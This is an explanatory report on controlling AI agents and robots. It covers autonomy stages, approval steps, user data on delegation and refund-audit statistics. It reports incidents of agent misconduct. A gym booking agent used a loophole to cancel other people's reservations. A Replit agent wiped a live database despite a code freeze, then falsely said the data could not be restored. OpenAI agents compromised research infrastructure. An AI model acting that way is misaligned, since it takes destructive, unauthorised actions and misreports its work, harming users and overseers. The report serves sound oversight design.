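The earliest control that would have limited the harm was a check in the booking system that the person cancelling a reservation owns it. This would also have stopped a dishonest customer acting without an agent. Andrew couldn't add the check because the software belonged to someone else. The earliest control he could have added was an approval step before any action that affected another person. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends human approval particularly where an agent deals with other companies' services or other users. Andrew could also have treated the bookings made months ahead as a warning and withdrawn the agent's access before it acted on the waiting list.

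Engadget asks whether users now have to tell an agent not to hack anything when they ask it to book a class. Adding such warnings to the prompt would be a weak defence, because nobody can list every shortcut in advance. ASD calls using such shortcuts specification gaming, in which a system technically achieves an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted.

The booking system could have made the cancellation reversible by marking the entry as cancelled and keeping its original place in the queue. Gym staff could then have put the person back, but only before the class filled up. After that, they would have had to take the place from another customer.

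The public account comes largely from Andrew and from his agent's messages. ASD's notice relies on the ABC's report. Neither Anthropic nor the software's developer had responded to requests for comment when Engadget wrote about the case.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

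The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. If he had relied on the agent's account, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or given up on them. Staff should check the backup system itself before accepting that data is lost.

A separate development database was the earliest control that would have limited the harm. The agent could have wiped that copy without affecting the live records, however it interpreted the instruction to freeze. But the freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt, and the agent's credential still worked on the live database.

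Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent could not change anything, and Replit later released one. The backups that saved Lemkin's data already existed, and Masad pointed out that users could restore a whole project with one click.

Separate databases address the cause most directly, because they protect users who forget to switch modes. But a developer eventually has to publish what the agent has built, and if the new version includes a faulty change to the database's structure, publishing it could still destroy live records. The safest time to take a backup is therefore just before each release, and someone should have practised restoring one.

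## Widening what an agent or robot may do

A company that can stop its agent and repair any damage it does can start to give the agent more freedom. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises beginning with lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. The company still has to decide how much evidence would justify that confidence. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds, which its staff now process by hand.

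### Five stages of autonomy

| Stage | What the refund agent does | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Reads live requests and records what it would do | It agrees with staff on several hundred cases, and someone has examined each disagreement | It opens records the task doesn't need, so the shop disconnects it |
| Propose | Drafts refunds, which an employee checks and makes | Staff rarely correct a draft, and the agent passes on cases it can't judge | Staff have to make more corrections |
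| Act with approval | Makes each refund after an employee approves it | Enough checked refunds, successful security tests and a stop drill that works | A refund goes out without approval, or approvers accept a planted fake |
| Act within limits | Makes refunds of up to \$50 alone, under a daily total | The same evidence for the next kind of refund, plus audits of completed ones | Audits find too many errors, a limit fails, or the model or its tools change |
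| Act more widely | Settles whole complaints by choosing a refund, replacement or credit | No further stage, but the shop must renew the permission at set dates | Any of the events above, or a missed audit |

Researchers have proposed several similar ladders of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, from least to most autonomous, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, because a developer can build an equally capable agent for any of these roles.

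An agent's permissions should widen for one kind of task at a time. The OpenAI agents that Udinmwen describes do well at checking training runs but fail at most complex inference coding, so a good record in the first job doesn't justify trusting them with the second. *Soei* (2026) proposes granting coding agents each level for one class of tasks and withdrawing it automatically if results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

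In demanding work, few agents may be ready for the later stages. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes a series of stages for agents that analyse satellite images after disasters. An agent would first have to pass benchmark tests, then work through past emergencies, and later run alongside human analysts so that its results can be compared with theirs. According to the paper, no agent has formally passed even the benchmark stage, because no benchmark reports both whether an agent succeeds consistently and whether it declines when it should.

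Some actions should stay with people however good the agent's record is. In the Microsoft system that Malik and colleagues describe, agents can never start the approval process for high-risk changes, whatever their history. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, so approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. A refund to a closed account is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it.

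OpenAI had to tighten restrictions after discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop.

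Researchers could tolerate the restriction more easily because they had other models to use. Similarly, the shop can restrict its agent more easily if employees still know how to make refunds and have time to do it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires the capacity to handle escalated cases before a system may act without continuous supervision.

### How much autonomy users grant

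Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study of how users loosen their control over agents. It draws on sessions in Claude Code and on 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's programming interface. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify much of the data instead of reading it themselves.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

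Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), which shows that they steer the work but not that they catch dangerous actions. An interruption also comes too late if an action does its damage within seconds.

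The experienced users were heavy users, who may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken time to change a setting they never liked.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

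In the data from customers' agents, 80% of tool calls appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible. Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when they didn't, and Anthropic couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests. The study covers only one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software work. Users may be slower to trust agents in fields where the work is harder to check.

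### Newer figures

More recent data suggest that users have continued to loosen their control. By August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, according to Anthropic. But the permission classifier is now the default, so a session without manual approval may still have automated checks.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction when the user seemed expert in the task, and five when the user seemed a novice. The difference is somewhat reassuring, because experts are better placed to notice a mistake.

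Users of OpenAI's Codex also delegate long jobs. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users had delegated at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated those times, and the sample included only users who had agreed to share their data. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June, the top 1% of daily users at OpenAI itself regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That equals two and a half agents working around the clock, which nobody can watch continuously.

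*AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, analysed outside data on Claude Code and found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length was 94 minutes in spring 2026. In 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for at most 30% of the time. The longest turns rose above 150 minutes soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range of 70 to 100. Anthropic had found no such jumps. But a long turn may involve little work. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated process to finish.

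### Whether models could handle more

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were catching up with what existing models could do. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

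Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR counts human time, while a 45-minute turn is the agent's own running time. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the agent has unused capability, since it could do five hours of human work in a 45-minute turn.

More fundamentally, capability doesn't show that an action was authorised or safe. The invoice agent was capable of renewing a subscription, but that didn't authorise it to do so. The gym assistant did harm because it was capable enough to find a flaw in the booking software. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which can't show what a company should allow.

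*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, describes a method for rating an agent's capability separately from the autonomy it is allowed. Capability sets the upper limit on autonomy. The company may then choose a lower level after considering the risk, whether it can reverse the agent's actions and who is accountable.

Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems that ExxonMobil keeps one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work without step-by-step supervision, but a person approves consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt other systems. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues don't report error rates,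 so the examples show how a company can apply the method but not whether it prevents accidents.

The overhang is probably real for work that people can check and undo. That gives a company a reason to test whether it still needs an approval step, but removing the step requires evidence about the particular task.

### What 300 clean refunds show

Suppose the shop's agent has made 300 refunds under \$50 with approval, all of them correct. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such refunds is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 refunds with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. At 50 refunds a day, the shop would reach 300 in six days and 3,000 in 60.

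A refund isn't clean just because nobody complained, since customers rarely complain about money they weren't owed. Someone has to compare each refund with the order and the returned goods. If these checks catch only 80% of wrong refunds, the bound rises to

$$\frac{3}{300 \times 0.8} = 1.25\%.$$

The shop should also count a proposal as a failure if the approver had to correct it, even if the customer received the right amount.

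Restarting the count after every failure would make the test too easy. An agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually make 300 correct refunds in a row, after about 1,900 refunds on average. The shop should restart the count only after a real change to the agent, and otherwise keep the failures in the count.

**Larger refunds.** The shop can learn almost nothing about \$5,000 refunds from the 300 cases, because they didn't include any. Expensive orders may involve damage claims or partial returns that the agent has never handled. Even if the failure rate were the same, each failure could cost 100 times as much. At a 1% failure rate, the expected loss is at most \$0.50 on a \$50 refund but \$50 on a \$5,000 one. To bring that back down to \$0.50, the shop would need to show that the failure rate is no higher than 0.01%, which would take 30,000 large refunds without a failure. At two large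 refunds a month, that would take 1,250 years, so an employee should keep deciding them.

**Hostile customers.** The rule of three works only if future customers resemble past ones. Suppose one customer in 1,000 currently tries a particular false story that always persuades the agent. The chance that none of the first 300 customers tried it is 74% ($0.999^{300}$). Once the story spreads online, hundreds may try it in a day. Testers therefore need to look for such tricks, and the payment service needs limits per customer and per day. Without a limit per customer, a fraudster could take \$5,000 in about a hundred small refunds.

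Malik and colleagues note that a model update can change what an agent does with the same input. In an afternoon, the shop can run the new version on the 300 saved requests, without sending any money, and examine every decision that differs. The test should include requests that nobody used to adjust the agent's instructions, because good results on familiar cases may not carry over to others.

On this evidence, the shop could reasonably let the agent make refunds under \$50 without approval, up to a total of \$2,000 a day. It could keep requiring approval for refunds between \$50 and \$200 while it collects evidence on those. OpenAI advises checking exactly what new authority the agent would receive, and whether monitoring and recovery would still work, before any such expansion.

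Audits then have to be frequent enough to reveal a decline. If the shop checks five of the 50 daily refunds and the failure rate jumps to 5%, it has only a 23% chance of finding a wrong refund on the first day and a 72% chance within five days. Checking every refund for the first six days after a model update would be safer.

### Moving a robot from a fenced cell to a shared aisle

The same reasoning applies when a company wants a wheeled robot to leave its fenced cell and carry totes along an aisle that people use. If the robot has moved 3,000 totes in the cell without a failure, its failure rate there is below about 0.1%. But the fence kept everyone out, so those moves provide no evidence about how the robot behaves around people.

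| Test in the cell | Does the result carry over to the aisle? |
|---|---|
| Gripping and lifting | Yes, if the totes, gripper and lighting stay the same |
| Refusing forbidden commands | Yes, if the controller is unchanged, though the company must add the aisle's own limits |
| Emergency stop | Partly: the circuit is the same, but people must be able to reach a button from anywhere in the aisle |
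| Stopping distance | No: repeat it on the aisle's floor and slopes with the heaviest load |
| Finding the way | No: repeat it with trolleys, badly parked pallets and moving people |
| Recovering from a dropped tote | No: the tote may now block an exit or trip someone |
| Losing the network connection | No: repeat it along the whole route |
| Detecting people | There is no result to carry over |

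The company also needs a new risk assessment, because the fence was the main protection and it has gone.

The robot's output may fall too. In an aisle three metres wide, a robot 0.8 metres wide leaves 1.1 metres on each side. That is less than the 1.6 metres of separation the robot in the earlier example needed at full speed, but more than the 0.65 metres or so it needed at 250 millimetres a second. It would have to slow down whenever someone passed, so the company can't assume it will still move as many totes an hour.

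Trials alone can't show that the robot is safe around people. Even if the company stages 3,000 crossings with a test dummy and the robot stops every time, it could still fail to stop in up to 0.1% of crossings. At 20 crossings a shift, that could mean five failures in 250 shifts. The company has to rely on a safety-rated scanner and stop circuit whose makers have analysed how each part can fail. The staged crossings then check that the installation works as designed.

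The robot could sensibly run in the aisle first with people kept out, then at reduced speed with trained staff, then at normal speed, and last with visitors and contractors present. It should go back a stage if anyone gets inside the separation distance before it slows down, or if the company moves the racks or changes the route. A new AI model would require new tests of gripping and navigation, but the stopping tests remain valid if the safety-rated control is fully separate from the model and the speed, load and brakes stay the same.

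### Going too slowly

Requiring approval for longer costs money. Suppose each approval takes \$2 of an employee's time. If the shop requires approval until it has 3,000 clean refunds instead of 300, the extra 2,700 approvals cost \$5,400. If the agent made those refunds alone and lost the full \$50 on 1% of them, the errors would cost \$1,350. For small refunds, the extra approvals aren't worth the money as protection against accidental errors. For \$5,000 refunds, the same failure rate would cost \$135,000, far more than the approvals.

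Programmers may also get more done with fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its permission classifier produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Keen users may have adopted it first, though, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

Employees who find the approved route too slow may use unapproved tools instead. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, published by Okta, which sells software for managing access, describes a March survey of 492 office workers in seven countries who had recently used AI at work. Of these, 52% had used an AI tool for work without approval, and 24% did so regularly. The question covered chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents, so the share using unapproved agents is probably smaller.

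Asked why they used unapproved tools, 80% of respondents said it was easier to use their own accounts, 78% said their team considered it normal, 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. Only 6% hadn't known that they needed approval, so reminding staff of the rules would probably achieve little. Faster approval would remove one reason, but the approved tools would also have to be convenient and meet staff's needs.

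More than 20% of people who used unapproved tools had shared login credentials with AI. An agent with an employee's password works outside the company's task limits, perhaps without any record. A strict approval process can therefore leave a company with less control than a moderate one if it leads employees to use unapproved tools. The company could take just a few days to approve agents that only read and draft, and keep the longer review for agents that change records or send money.

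### Going too fast

The opposite danger is that people come to trust the agent out of habit. A clerk who has approved 300 good refunds may stop reading the prompts, and the clean record then partly reflects the clerk's inattention. In Anthropic's approval study, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. Planting an occasional fake request, as in the approval policy for the invoice agent, would show whether the clerk is still checking.

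Permissions also tend to accumulate. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code's command-line users who had standing rules letting some shell commands run without approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows it to do almost anything. A user who only wanted to stop being asked to approve one script may have granted much broader permission.

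An employee who needs a permission has a reason to ask for it, but usually nobody has a similar reason to ask for its removal. OpenAI therefore prefers time-limited permissions to permanent ones. In Microsoft's system, elevated access for configuration changes lasts at most eight hours, and agents can use it only through tested playbooks. The shop could let its \$50 permission expire after 90 days unless the refunds manager reviews the audits and renews it. If the manager forgets, the agent goes back to asking for approval, which costs the shop about \$100 a day in staff time.
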